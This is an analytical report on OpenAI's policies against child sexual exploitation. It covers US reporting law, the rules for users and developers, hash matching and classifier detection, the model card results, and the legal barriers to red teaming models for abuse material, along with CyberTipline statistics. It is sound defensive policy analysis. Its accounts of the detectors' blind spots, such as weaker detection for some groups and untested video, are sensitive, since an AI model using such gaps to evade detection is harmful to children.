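# OpenAI's 2025 statement on combating child sexual exploitation and abuse

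## What the statement says and why OpenAI published it

OpenAI published *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* on its website on 29 September 2025. The statement describes how the company, which makes ChatGPT, tries to stop people from using its AI models to sexually exploit children. It sets out what users and developers may not do, how OpenAI looks for violations, when it reports people and which laws it wants changed.

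The statement spells out the abbreviations CSAM and CSEM but doesn't define either term. CSAM, child sexual abuse material, means images or video that show the sexual abuse or sexually explicit conduct of a minor. CSEM, child sexual exploitation material, is a wider class that also includes content that sexualises minors without meeting the legal definition of CSAM. The difference between them affects who gets reported to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit that runs a reporting system called the CyberTipline, reviews what companies send and passes it to law enforcement.

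### The duty to report

Section 2258A of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Reporting requirements of providers*, determines which of OpenAI's promises are legal obligations and which are voluntary. An online provider that obtains "actual knowledge" of an apparent CSAM offence must report it to the CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible. It may also report an offence that someone seems to be planning, but need not. The provider largely decides what to include in the report beyond the basics.

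The U.S. *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), known as the REPORT Act, extended this duty to child sex trafficking and the online enticement of minors. Providers must now keep the contents of a report for a year, up from 90 days. The Act also raised the maximum fines for knowingly and wilfully failing to report. For a provider with at least 100 million monthly users, the maximum rose from $150,000 to $850,000 for a first failure and from $300,000 to $1 million for a later one. Smaller providers face up to $600,000 for a first failure and $850,000 for a later one.

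Under the privacy clause of section 2258A (U.S. Code, 2022), providers do not have to monitor their users, and a 2018 amendment added "search, screen, or scan for" to the list of things the law does not require. A provider that never scans uploads may therefore have little to report, and it breaks no federal reporting rule. OpenAI's scanning of uploads is voluntary under this statute, but the company must report what the scans find once someone there knows about it.

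### Why September 2025

OpenAI gives two reasons for publishing. It wants to share patterns of abuse it has seen and blocked, so other companies can learn from them, and it wants legislators to protect companies that test their models for this kind of misuse. It does not say that an incident, deadline or product launch prompted the statement.

In the same month, OpenAI announced teen-safety measures for ChatGPT and released Sora, an app for making and sharing AI-generated video. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), an overview from the following month, describes the teen measures: a system that estimates whether a user is under 18, a more restricted ChatGPT for those who seem to be, and parental controls. A commentary in Tech Policy Press, *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*, grouped the commitment to age prediction with similar steps by Meta,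 YouTube, Roblox and others. It is reasonable to infer, from the dates alone, that the child-exploitation statement was part of the same push, and that OpenAI had reason to spell out its rules when it was about to give many more people access to a video generator.

One origin of the statement dates to April 2024, when OpenAI adopted the Safety by Design principles, which are voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2024). Thorn, a nonprofit that builds tools against child sexual abuse, and All Tech Is Human, an organisation concerned with technology's effects on society, led the drafting. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Stability AI were among the other companies that signed. The 2025 statement doesn't name the principles, but parts of it follow them closely.

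| Commitment of April 2024 | Counterpart in September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Source training data responsibly, remove CSAM and CSEM, report confirmed CSAM | Recurs almost word for word |
| Address adversarial misuse | More specific: fingerprint matching, classifiers, human review, investigators who look for banned users |
| Encourage developers to take ownership of safety | More specific: notice, a chance to act, then a ban |
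| Use feedback loops and repeated stress-testing | In-house experts refine the safeguards; stress-testing comes up mainly as something the law obstructs |
| Release models only after a child-safety evaluation | A general mention of protections before deployment, with no evaluation described |
| Remove new AI-generated CSAM from the platform | Blocking, bans and reports, but no separate pledge on removal |
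| Invest in research and future technology | Missing as a commitment |
| Publish a progress update every year | Missing |

The lack of a yearly update, in the last row, matters most to outsiders because an update would let them check whether OpenAI's practice had changed. The 2025 statement describes what OpenAI does at one moment, but not whether it does more or less than the year before.

### Rules for users and developers

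The statement begins by prohibiting the use of any OpenAI service to exploit, endanger or sexualise a person under 18. It bans CSAM, "whether or not any portion is AI generated", along with the grooming of minors and sexual or violent roleplay by minors. The list also covers harms other than sexual abuse, including showing minors graphic self-harm or violence, promoting unhealthy dieting or exercise to them, shaming their bodies, setting them dangerous challenges and giving them access to age-restricted goods. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms of service, reproduces the same list from OpenAI's usage policies, so this part of the statement restates existing rules.

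OpenAI also promises to detect and remove CSAM and CSEM from its training data and to report confirmed CSAM. It aims to prevent its models from ever acquiring the ability to produce such material. OpenAI doesn't say how much it found or in which datasets, so readers have to take this part on trust. In a letter to two US senators the previous December, Chan Park (2024), the company's policy head for the US and Canada, described a broader filter that also removed sexually explicit material in general during training. The 2025 statement doesn't mention this broader filter.

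OpenAI bans users who try to generate or upload the forbidden material and reports them to NCMEC. Some people then open new accounts, and an OpenAI investigations team looks for them. OpenAI does not disclose how often they go undetected.

OpenAI is more lenient with developers, the businesses and individuals who build apps on its models through its API (the interface that lets one program call another). When OpenAI sees one of an app's users trying to generate or upload CSAM or CSEM, it notifies the developer, who can resolve the problem by banning that user. OpenAI bans the developer only after a persistent pattern that the developer has failed to fix. In addition, apps aimed at minors may not allow sexually explicit or even suggestive content.

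The statement names ChatGPT and covers the API through the developer rules, but it does not name Sora. Its general terms ("any OpenAI service", outputs in "text, images, audio or video") include a video app. Park had also told the senators that the company's protections extended to the first version of Sora, with stricter moderation thresholds whenever a video seemed to depict a minor. However, that letter predates the Sora app by nine months, and the app was a different product with a much wider audience. Park also disclosed that OpenAI checked all image uploads against one of NCMEC's fingerprint lists, except those from customers who met "stringent requirements" for an exemption. The 2025 statement does not mention exemptions, so it is unclear whether any still applied by then.

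OpenAI has since told API customers in more detail what it hopes they will do. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* is a checklist for developers of any size. Its starting items are to

- prohibit child sexual exploitation in the app's own terms and give users a visible way to report it;
- tie every upload to a particular user;
- use fingerprint matching for known CSAM and classifiers for new material;
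- register with NCMEC or a local hotline before there is anything to report;
- keep records that investigators can use, and decide in advance who handles urgent cases.

In the second item, OpenAI asks developers to send a "safety identifier" with each request. This is a stable string that stands for one end user, which the developer makes by scrambling the person's email address or username. Without it, OpenAI can see that somebody in an app asked for something forbidden but has trouble telling the developer who. The developer needs to know, because under the 2025 rule it can keep its access by banning the offender. OpenAI is fairly explicit about this incentive, saying that identifiers lower the chance that one person's misuse will disrupt service for the whole organisation.

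Most of the checklist is advice. OpenAI calls it a starting point and "not legal advice or a universal standard of care", and it asks developers only to "consider" some of the stronger measures, such as fingerprint matching and permanent bans. It also tells developers not to treat its free moderation tool as a substitute for dedicated CSAM detection. The tool has a category for sexual content involving minors, but that category works only on text.

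### Three cases

Examples make the definitions easier to judge. The first is a real photograph of a child being sexually abused. It is illegal to make, share or possess, a provider that knows of it must report it, and OpenAI bans the uploader. OpenAI's policy goes further than the law only when a photograph sexualises a child but stops short of the "sexually explicit conduct" in the federal definition. Such a photograph would be CSEM, which OpenAI also forbids.

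Photorealistic AI-generated images that show no real child are a harder legal case. In 1996, Congress banned sexually explicit images that only appear to show a minor. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down the ban for images made without real minors. Congress passed a narrower version in 2003. The current definitions, in the chapter of federal law on *Sexual Exploitation and Other Abuse of Children* (2022), cover computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from a real minor and images altered to show an identifiable minor. It is not fully settled how much of the first category would survive the Court's 2002 reasoning.

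Prosecutors can also use obscenity law, which does not depend on whether a real child was involved. The Congressional Research Service's *Child Pornography* explains that a work is obscene only if it appeals to prurient interest by community standards, depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and, taken as a whole, lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. But the Supreme Court held in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that merely possessing obscene material in private is protected.

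State law fills part of the gap. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), a set of policy proposals from April of that year, cites a count by the organisation Enough Abuse of 45 states with laws on AI-generated or computer-edited CSAM by August 2025. OpenAI's own rule avoids this legal complexity by banning CSAM however it was made, along with attempts to produce it. The company evidently thinks the law on attempts is less clear than its policy, because in the same document it asks states to criminalise deliberate attempts to produce CSAM even where a safeguard blocks the output.

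OpenAI's policy differs most from the law on written stories. Federal child pornography law concerns visual depictions, so neither it nor the reporting duty that depends on it applies to a story that sexualises a fictional child. Such a story could in principle be obscene, subject to the same three conditions and the same exception for private possession. OpenAI prohibits these stories outright and bans the accounts of users who try to generate them.

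The statement gives three different accounts of whether OpenAI reports users who try to generate sexual stories about minors. Near the top, it says OpenAI reports any user who attempts to generate or upload "CSAM or CSEM", which would seem to include stories if written text counts as CSEM. Further down, it says the Child Safety Team reports "all instances of CSAM", including uploads and requests, but doesn't mention CSEM. The passage on stories and sexual roleplay says OpenAI bans the accounts but reports them "when apparent CSAM is involved". Under that wording, a story with no image attached leads to a ban but no report. The October 2025 overview gives another version, in which OpenAI reports attempts to upload the material, and monitors for and blocks attempts to produce it.

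These may be careless paraphrases of one internal rule. The narrowest wording is probably the closest to what OpenAI does in practice, because it is the most specific to stories and follows the statute. Still, the difference between "CSAM or CSEM" and "apparent CSAM" matters a lot to a person whose account is at stake or anyone trying to interpret a count of reports.

### Warnings since November 2026

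The promise of immediate bans became harder to interpret a year later. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced new measures in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, including an image classifier and warnings for ChatGPT users. According to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026), the warnings go to people whose prompts seek material that sexualises children. They direct users to specialised support and come with a 24-hour suspension.

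According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI interrupts the attempt, explains the possible consequences, removes the flagged conversation and pauses access to ChatGPT for a day, while keeping the specialist support available. Repeated violations may lead to longer restrictions and eventually to account closure or a report to the authorities.

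With the new scheme, OpenAI appears to have retreated from its 2025 position on at least some conduct. In 2025 it wrote that it reported "requests" as well as uploads and immediately banned the accounts. A prompt seeking sexualised material of children is, on its face, a request. Under the new scheme, the first such prompt can lead to a one-day suspension, with account closure and a report reserved for repeated prompts.

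A more charitable reading is that the warnings cover less serious behaviour that OpenAI had not previously handled consistently: vague or exploratory prompts, attempts to find material elsewhere, and text that sexualises minors without any image. Newsroom America does describe the warnings as interrupting attempts to *find* abusive material, whereas the 2025 rule covers generating and uploading it. Neither outlet lists uploads among the behaviour that leads to a warning, and the legal duty to report known CSAM has no exception for first offenders, so it is fairly safe to assume that someone who uploads CSAM still faces a ban and a report. It is uncertain what now happens after a first explicit request to generate it.

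The graduated approach has a precedent in OpenAI's April 2026 proposals, which recommended that AI companies answer signs of exploitative intent with "friction, throttling, escalation" and that a human review a case before the company reports it. Both recommendations fit poorly with a rule that every attempt leads straight to a ban.

It is unclear whether OpenAI has revised the 2025 statement to fit the warnings. In its November announcement, OpenAI linked to the statement as a description of its "ongoing work", which suggests the company still stands by it.

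The case for warning people first is based on deterrence research. Newsroom America lists the advisers OpenAI consulted: Protect Children, the Lucy Faithfull Foundation (a British charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse) and two university researchers, Joel Scanlan (Tasmania) and Caoilte Ó Ciardha (Kent). It also mentions an independent evaluation of a trial of deterrent messages. This is very likely the trial on Pornhub's British site in 2022 and 2023, which Scanlan and colleagues evaluated. People who searched there for terms associated with CSAM saw a warning and a chatbot that directed them to a confidential helpline. These searches declined during the trial, and in most sessions where the warning appeared, the user did not search for such terms again.

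That is encouraging evidence for a cheap intervention, with some limits. The evaluators tracked searches over time and did not randomly assign visitors to see a warning, so other changes on the site could account for part of the decline. They also could not observe whether people who stopped searching there continued elsewhere. A person who types a forbidden term on a pornography site may be acting on impulse, which a warning can interrupt. But someone who repeatedly rewords a chatbot prompt to get past a refusal has already persisted through one obstacle, so the Pornhub result gives much less reason to expect that a message will stop them.

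## Tests of the detection tools and legal limits on testing models

OpenAI can warn, ban or report users only after it detects what they are doing. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes four layers of detection: hash matching, an image classifier, monitoring of prompts and conversations, and human review. It gives no error rate for any of them, though OpenAI concedes that even the most advanced systems "aren't foolproof".

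### How each layer works

Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of material already confirmed as CSAM. Most systems use perceptual fingerprints, which depend on how an image looks, so a resized copy has nearly the same fingerprint as the original. PDQ, a Meta tool that OpenAI recommends to developers, gives each image a 256-bit fingerprint, and two images match if only a few bits of their fingerprints differ. OpenAI checks uploads against a library vetted by Thorn and against files flagged by its own child safety team.

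Hash matching produces few false alarms because a person has already reviewed the original. But it can't find novel CSAM, whose fingerprints aren't yet on any list, including new photographs and newly generated images. NCMEC now offers companies a fingerprint list for AI-generated CSAM, which helps detect images already in circulation but not new ones that a user is trying to generate.

OpenAI ran Thorn's classifier on uploads to detect novel CSAM. Hive, which offers a classifier it developed with Thorn, explains in its customer guide, *CSAM Detection*, how the software works. It converts an image or video into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content, and deletes the original. A model then uses those numbers to score from 0 to 1 how likely the content is to be CSAM.

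A company using a classifier has to choose the score at which an item is flagged. Lowering this threshold raises recall, the share of all abusive items that the tool flags. It usually also lowers precision, the share of flagged items that are abusive, because more innocent items get flagged. Buyers have had little information to guide this choice. As Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* pointed out, a safety engineer typically can't learn how often a vendor's tool misses AI-generated CSAM, or whether it does worse on video than on still images.

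Image detection tools cannot catch a written request with no file attached, or a roleplay that becomes abusive over many messages, so OpenAI monitors prompts and conversations for these. The 2025 statement gives few details of how, but OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, a technical report on a moderation model, describes the company's general method. Small, fast classifiers select content for closer review, and an internal model called Safety Reasoner checks that content against a written policy. Sometimes this check runs in the background so that users don't have to wait, and OpenAI intervenes afterwards if it finds a problem.

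*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* puts safety reasoning at up to 16% of total computing in some of OpenAI's recent launches. Because the closer look takes so much computing, the small classifiers go first, and Safety Reasoner never assesses what they pass over.

OpenAI's human experts review a case only after a classifier flags possible abuse, so they can correct false alarms but will not find abuse that the classifier missed.

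### The November 2026 classifier

OpenAI offers its new image classifier free to vetted organisations. According to Newsroom America, it is the first broadly available classifier with a separate signal for whether suspected CSAM may be AI-generated. NCMEC helped design, train and evaluate it.

In the accompanying model card, a document describing how a model was built and how well it works, OpenAI (2026) distinguishes an offline evaluation from an online one. NCMEC helped OpenAI get access to restricted data from past cases for training and evaluation. The online evaluation used images uploaded by users. AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026), a news summary, adds that the images came from ChatGPT and that results may differ on other services.

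OpenAI estimated that, on the uploaded images, the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. It also estimated that a flagged image was about twice as likely to be abusive. The second estimate follows from the first, because precision is the number of abusive images flagged divided by the total number flagged. If the number of abusive images flagged stays the same and the total falls to 52% of what it was, precision rises by a factor of 1/0.52, or about 1.9.

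The estimate also implies that the old tool's precision was at most about 52%. If OpenAI can discard 48% of the flags and lose almost no abusive images, then at least about 48% of the old flags were false alarms. The precision could be almost anything below that limit, since a rise from 5% to 10% fits the estimate as well as a rise from 40% to 77%. The old tool was probably Thorn's classifier, which OpenAI named in 2025, though Newsroom America doesn't identify it.

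Two classifiers can also find "roughly the same number" of abusive images and both miss many others. To estimate how many abusive images there are in a stream of uploads, reviewers have to check a large sample of what the tools did not flag.

The other figures in Newsroom America's account come from three early partners. Reviewers at fal, which hosts image and video generators for developers, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as novel CSAM. That is good precision, but it covers only the images the classifier scored highest. At invideo AI, a video-making service, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. This is not comparable with fal's 72%, because a ban depends on the company's rules as well as on the image. SafetyKit, which sells moderation software, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. A tool that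 flagged nearly everything could also reach 90%, so this figure means little without a matching figure for precision.

The most worrying result is a racial gap in detection. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the main detection signal flagged about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card. The classifier therefore missed about 39% of the images tagged as Black and 10% to 16% of those in the other groups, which made it between two and a half and four times as likely to miss an image tagged as Black.

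Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that, if the test images resemble real cases, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected. They want OpenAI to investigate the cause and show improvement. They also credit the company for disclosing the gap, because no other developer of such a classifier publishes a model card and nobody can tell whether rival tools do better. They expect similar problems elsewhere, given earlier findings of bias in text moderation and image filtering. The data, which OpenAI gets from third parties, may be part of the cause. US racial categories are in any case a poor measure of how a person looks.

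Some of this praise comes from people close to the launch. ROOST, a nonprofit that makes free safety software, worked with OpenAI to connect the classifier to its review tool, Coop. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) identifies Camille François, one of the five people who wrote the assessment, as a member of ROOST. François, Matias and Margaret Mitchell had also campaigned earlier that year for this kind of model card. This is a reason to be more careful with the judgement in the assessment's title that the card is "a great step forward". It doesn't cast doubt on the 61.3% figure, which comes from OpenAI and is unfavourable to the company.

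ROOST mentions two other shortcomings that OpenAI disclosed. The classifier does worse on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI has not tested it on video. The lack of video testing is a gap in the evidence because ChatGPT accepts video uploads, although Thorn sells a classifier that covers video.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a good classifier can be wrong about most of what it flags when abuse is rare. Suppose people upload a million images to a service, 100 of which are abusive, and the classifier catches 85% of the abusive images and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones. It would catch 85 abusive images and miss 15, but it would also flag about 1,000 innocent images. Only about 8% of its roughly 1,085 flags would be correct.

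The same hypothetical classifier looks very different if abuse is more common:

| Abusive images per million | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 850 | about 1,000 | 46% |
| 500,000 | 425,000 | 500 | 99.9% |

The bottom row resembles a test set in which half the images are abusive. A developer could measure 99.9% precision on such a set, then put the classifier on a general service and see precision fall to 8% with no fault in the software. OpenAI's model card explains this problem, which is one reason to give more weight to the online evaluation than to precision on a prepared set.

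If the service in the top row banned and reported people on the classifier's score alone, it could accuse about 1,000 innocent users to catch 85 offenders. Reviewers can prevent that by checking all 1,085 flags. Cutting the number of flags by 48% while still finding the same 85 abusive images would leave about 564 flags to check and raise precision to 15%. Reviewers would have much less work and see fewer disturbing images, but about 85% of the flagged images would still be innocent.

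According to AiSeek, OpenAI accepts that a score can't settle whether an image is abusive. It gives the classifier only to organisations that have a way to review flagged content and report it to NCMEC. Review doesn't help with the 15 missed images, which only a better classifier or a lower threshold could catch. A lower threshold would also produce more false alarms and require more reviewers.

### OpenAI's argument for legal protection

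OpenAI blames the law for part of the difficulty in testing its safeguards. With the unstated step filled in, its argument runs as follows:

1. US law prohibits creating or possessing CSAM.
2. Red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave in order to find its weaknesses, may involve giving a model CSAM or may lead the model to produce some.
3. Good intentions do not reliably protect a tester from prosecution.
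4. Developers therefore need protection in statute before they can test thoroughly.

OpenAI overstates the law when it writes that red teaming with CSAM is illegal "even simulated". Since the Supreme Court's 2002 decision, the law on images that show no real child has been less settled than OpenAI implies.

The uncertainty offers testers little reassurance, because they can't know beforehand whether an output will resemble a real child. Federal law offers a defence to a person who possesses fewer than three such images and promptly destroys or reports them. But the defence doesn't cover creating the images, and a serious test of an image generator may involve thousands of outputs.

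Thorough testing may not always require illegal images. Written stories fall outside federal child pornography law, so a company can test whether a model produces them with much less legal risk. Testing an image generator also creates no illegal image if the model refuses the request. But the tests are meant to find failures in the safeguards, and when those safeguards fail, the model may produce an illegal image.

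Detection tools are also easier to test than generators, because the abusive images already exist and NCMEC can lawfully hold them. OpenAI evaluated its 2026 classifier on such material. The law explains quite well why a company might hesitate to test an image generator, but it does not explain why the 2025 statement gives no error rates for hash matching or classifiers.

For generators, one alternative is to test component abilities. A developer can check separately whether a model produces adult sexual images and whether it depicts children. A model that can do both may be able to combine them, even if it never saw CSAM in training. A model that lacks one ability is probably safer. However, these tests show only what the model might be capable of, not whether the filters around it would stop the combination, which matters most for a product already on the market.

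In *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI*, the Tech Coalition, an industry group that works on online child safety, recommends tests that imitate real offenders' behaviour as closely as the law allows. Thorn sells child-safety red teaming as a service. Both examples suggest that companies can do useful work without new legislation, though OpenAI complains about the legal limit on how closely tests can imitate offenders.

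Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, agrees with OpenAI that testers need legal protection but is more critical of the industry. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* describes Stanford research that recommends a federal safe harbour, a rule that would let companies test their models for CSAM without fear of prosecution. Pfefferkorn made the case again in the *New York Times* in January 2026, after Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, produced sexualised images of people without their consent. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* quotes the central claim that current law fails to distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users. But Pfefferkorn also wrote that AI companies "can and should do more" and that the industry has misused the term "red teaming".

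The op-ed called for immediate congressional hearings and cited a precedent. As Newser recounts, the Justice Department began protecting good-faith cybersecurity researchers in 2022, after major hacks by Russian adversaries. The protection was a charging policy for federal prosecutors. A similar policy for CSAM testing could come sooner than an act of Congress, but a later administration could withdraw it and it would not bind state prosecutors.

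A safe harbour for developers alone would let OpenAI test its models more thoroughly, but the public would still depend on OpenAI to disclose the results. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* argues that outside researchers who probe AI systems lack the legal protection that software security researchers have, and that companies' terms forbid much of their work.

### New York and the United Kingdom

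The one bill OpenAI names in its 2025 statement would do little about the problem the statement describes. The New York State Senate's *Child Sexual Abuse Material Prevention Act* (2025), which Senator Michelle Hinchey introduced that January, amends only the section of state law on unlawfully disseminating or publishing an intimate image. It widens an exception for people who report or investigate unlawful conduct with law enforcement or NCMEC to also cover actions to prevent, identify, classify or monitor prohibited images.

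The bill doesn't mention AI or red teaming. It doesn't change New York's separate offences for sexual material involving children, and a state can't grant immunity from federal law. The bill might give a little more protection to a company that shares a suspect image with NCMEC, but a company whose test produced CSAM would still face the federal prohibition.

Assembly member Alex Bores introduced a companion bill, the New York State Assembly's *Child Sexual Abuse Material Prevention Act* (2025), six days after Hinchey introduced the Senate version. Legilist's *S 3174*, a page from a bill-tracking site, lists the Senate version as still in the Codes Committee, with its latest action on 7 January 2026.

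In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let "authorised testers" check whether AI systems can create images of child sexual abuse. Under existing law, developers risked criminal liability if they ran such tests. According to the Christian campaigning charity CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems* (2025), the testers would include technology companies and child protection charities. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that they could examine a model before its release.

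Under a general safe harbour, someone caught with abuse images could claim to have been testing a model. Authorisation addresses this problem because the government knows who the testers are before they begin. It can also cover charities, which a developers-only rule would exclude. However, it gives no protection to researchers who lack official permission.

The bill became law on 29 April 2026. According to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), only some provisions took effect on 29 June. In August, the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) still marked section 72, on AI tools for generating abuse images, as "prospective", meaning not yet in force. The Act's passage therefore does not show that authorised testing has begun.

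### What the April 2026 Blueprint adds

OpenAI made its request more specific in its April 2026 policy proposals, the Child Safety Blueprint. It asks every state for a safe harbour that explicitly covers "safety research and red-teaming", along with detection, reporting and the preservation of evidence. It asks the federal government for clear protections for image-based red teaming, in collaboration with the Justice Department. These requests address the problem much more directly than the New York bill does. OpenAI accepts that the protection should not shield negligent, reckless or unlawful conduct. It doesn't say who would decide whether a test was in good faith, or whether a company would have to register its tests or publish the results.

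OpenAI's proposal to criminalise blocked attempts to generate child sexual abuse material makes legal protection for red teamers more necessary, because they make such attempts on purpose to test models. Without an exception for testing, they could be prosecuted even when the model refuses and produces no image.

Much of the rest of the Blueprint covers what companies send to NCMEC. OpenAI recommends that each CyberTipline report identify the suspect's accounts, include the file and the prompt where available, give the location and sequence of events, and say whether the case is urgent. It also recommends that companies combine related files into one report and include enough of a conversation for an investigator to understand it. OpenAI wants companies to label material as AI-generated with high confidence, suspected to be AI-generated, or of unknown origin. The new classifier's extra signal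 could help with this labeling.

The Blueprint calls for human review before a report is made, which makes sense because when abuse is rare, automatic reports could overwhelm investigators with false alarms. OpenAI recommends that companies use "audited AI systems" for detection, but it sets no minimum recall or precision and doesn't specify who should do the auditing. Outsiders could still be unable to tell how much abuse a company's tools miss, even if the company followed every recommendation.

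## What OpenAI has observed and reported

OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 CyberTipline reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. That is about 700 a day, up from about five a day two years earlier.

### The abuse OpenAI describes

In its 2025 statement, OpenAI describes in general terms the misuse it has seen. Some users ask a model to generate CSAM or other content that sexualises minors. Some upload existing CSAM and ask ChatGPT to describe it. Others try to draw the model into fiction or roleplay that sexualises minors, occasionally uploading CSAM as part of the story.

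OpenAI doesn't say how often any of this happens, over what period or in which products. Its account is good evidence that each kind of abuse occurs, but almost no evidence of which is most common. It also covers only the abuse that OpenAI's own systems and staff noticed.

A report from an AI company may concern an uploaded photograph of a real child that has circulated for years, with no AI-generated image involved, so the number of reports is not a count of AI-generated CSAM.

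### OpenAI's half-yearly counts

The table compares OpenAI's totals for the first half of each year.

| January to June | CyberTipline reports | Pieces of content | Items per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.4 |
| 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 0.99 |
| 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.00 |

The number of reports rose about 79-fold in the first year and 1.7-fold in the second. The number of content items rose only 23-fold in the first year, so much of the 79-fold increase came from OpenAI putting fewer items in each report. At the earlier average of 3.4 items per report, the 74,559 items from 2025 would have filled about 21,700 reports.

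OpenAI doesn't explain the fall in items per report. In 2024 its staff may have put everything they found on one user into a single report, while by 2025 a more automated system may have filed a report for each detection. More users may also have uploaded only a single file. In the first half of 2025 there were 468 more reports than items, so at least 468 reports must have contained no file. These could be supplemental reports or reports about text.

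If the main cause was a switch to one report per detection, that switch fits poorly with OpenAI's April 2026 advice that companies combine related files into one report. OpenAI's own reports still averaged one item each in the half-year when it gave that advice, which would be consistent with the advice only if most of the people it reports are caught with a single file.

OpenAI sent 126,597 reports in early 2025, but the number of people they concern is unknown and could be much lower. In the notes to its figures, OpenAI explains that it may send several reports about the same user or file if it finds the material in different instances. The total also includes supplemental reports, which add information on especially serious cases such as ongoing abuse. Someone who uploads the same image on three occasions could account for three pieces of content and three reports, or four with a supplemental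 report.

The notes give no reason for the growth. More users, wider use of image uploads, better detection and a larger review team would each raise the total, even if the share of users who commit abuse stayed the same. The count could also fall without any change in what users attempt, if the warnings that OpenAI introduced in November 2026 replace reports for some first offences.

The rise probably began before 2025. NCMEC received 6,835 AI-linked reports in the first half of 2024, according to its *Spike in online crimes against children a “wake-up call”* (2025). In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn gives a total of about 67,000 for all of 2024 and notes that Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports of all kinds that year. Even if all of Amazon's reports were AI-linked and arrived in the second half, other organizations must have sent at least 29,000 AI-linked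 reports in those six months. OpenAI was very likely one of them, though these totals don't show its share.

### Why report counts are a poor measure of abuse

National report totals depend partly on how companies report incidents. NCMEC received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024, a fall of 43%. However, companies had begun to bundle related incidents into one report, and Thorn's *What the 2024 NCMEC CyberTipline report says about child safety* puts the number of separate incidents in 2024 at 29.2 million. Bundling therefore accounts for more than half of the apparent fall.

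Part of the rest also came from a change in practice. Yiota Souras of NCMEC testified to Congress that Meta had stopped reporting some images that broke its own rules but did not meet the legal definition of child pornography. Souras said the lower count did not mean fewer crimes and blamed many platforms for leaving cases undetected and unreported. NCMEC cautions that its figures represent "only a level of reporting" and do not measure prevalence.

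### OpenAI's share of the national total

In 2025 the CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports containing 61.8 million images, videos and other files, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Just over 300 companies sent reports, and five of them sent more than three quarters of the total. Meta sent nearly 11 million. OpenAI's reports from the first half of the year were about 0.35% of the annual total. If it filed twice as many in the second half, its share would still be about 1%.

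Companies as a whole sent about 2.9 files per report, compared with OpenAI's one. Only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos they sent were unique.

OpenAI is much more prominent among reports with what NCMEC calls a "nexus" to generative AI. NCMEC counted more than 1.5 million of these in 2025 and gave a breakdown in NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026):

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
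|---|---|
| Submissions from Amazon AI Services | 1.1 million |
| Use of AI tools to alter or manipulate CSAM files, without prompts | over 145,000 |
| AI link present, but its role unclear | over 133,000 |
| Attempts to generate CSAM with uploaded images and text prompts | over 30,000 |
| CSAM that other companies found in training data | over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | over 7,000 |
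| Other uses, such as chat-based grooming | over 3,000 |

Amazon's reports came from scanning public web data before using it to train models, not from anything users had done with Amazon's AI. For months, few people outside the company knew this. Pfefferkorn recounts that in July 2025 the *New York Times* reported, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet, that NCMEC had received 485,000 reports of AI-related CSAM in six months. Amazon submitted 380,000 of them, and OpenAI submitted the second most, about 75,000.

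In September NCMEC gave a lower total for the same six months: 440,419 reports, compared with 6,835 a year earlier. Its senior vice president, John Shehan, said the statistics in the announcement "represent children experiencing unthinkable harm".

In January 2026 Bloomberg revealed that none of Amazon's reports involved AI-generated material. The reports were matches to fingerprints of known CSAM, and Amazon had set its matching threshold so loosely that it expected many false positives. Amazon (2026) then disclosed in a letter to Chuck Grassley, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, that human reviewers had confirmed only 4,376 of its 1,098,047 reports as CSAM. The other 99.6% were false positives, and Amazon retracted them.

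The usual view that hash matching rarely produces false alarms holds when the match has to be close and a person checks the result, but Amazon did neither before it reported. In a March 2026 letter to NCMEC, Grassley (2026) still cited the misleading figure of 440,419 reports as evidence that AI-related cases were soaring, although the same letter referred to Bloomberg's article.

Without the reports that Amazon retracted, the AI-linked total for 2025 is about 400,000. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* cites a matching figure from the research institute Childlight and compares it with 4,700 in 2023. But NCMEC's other categories add up to only about 330,000, which leaves some 70,000 reports unexplained.

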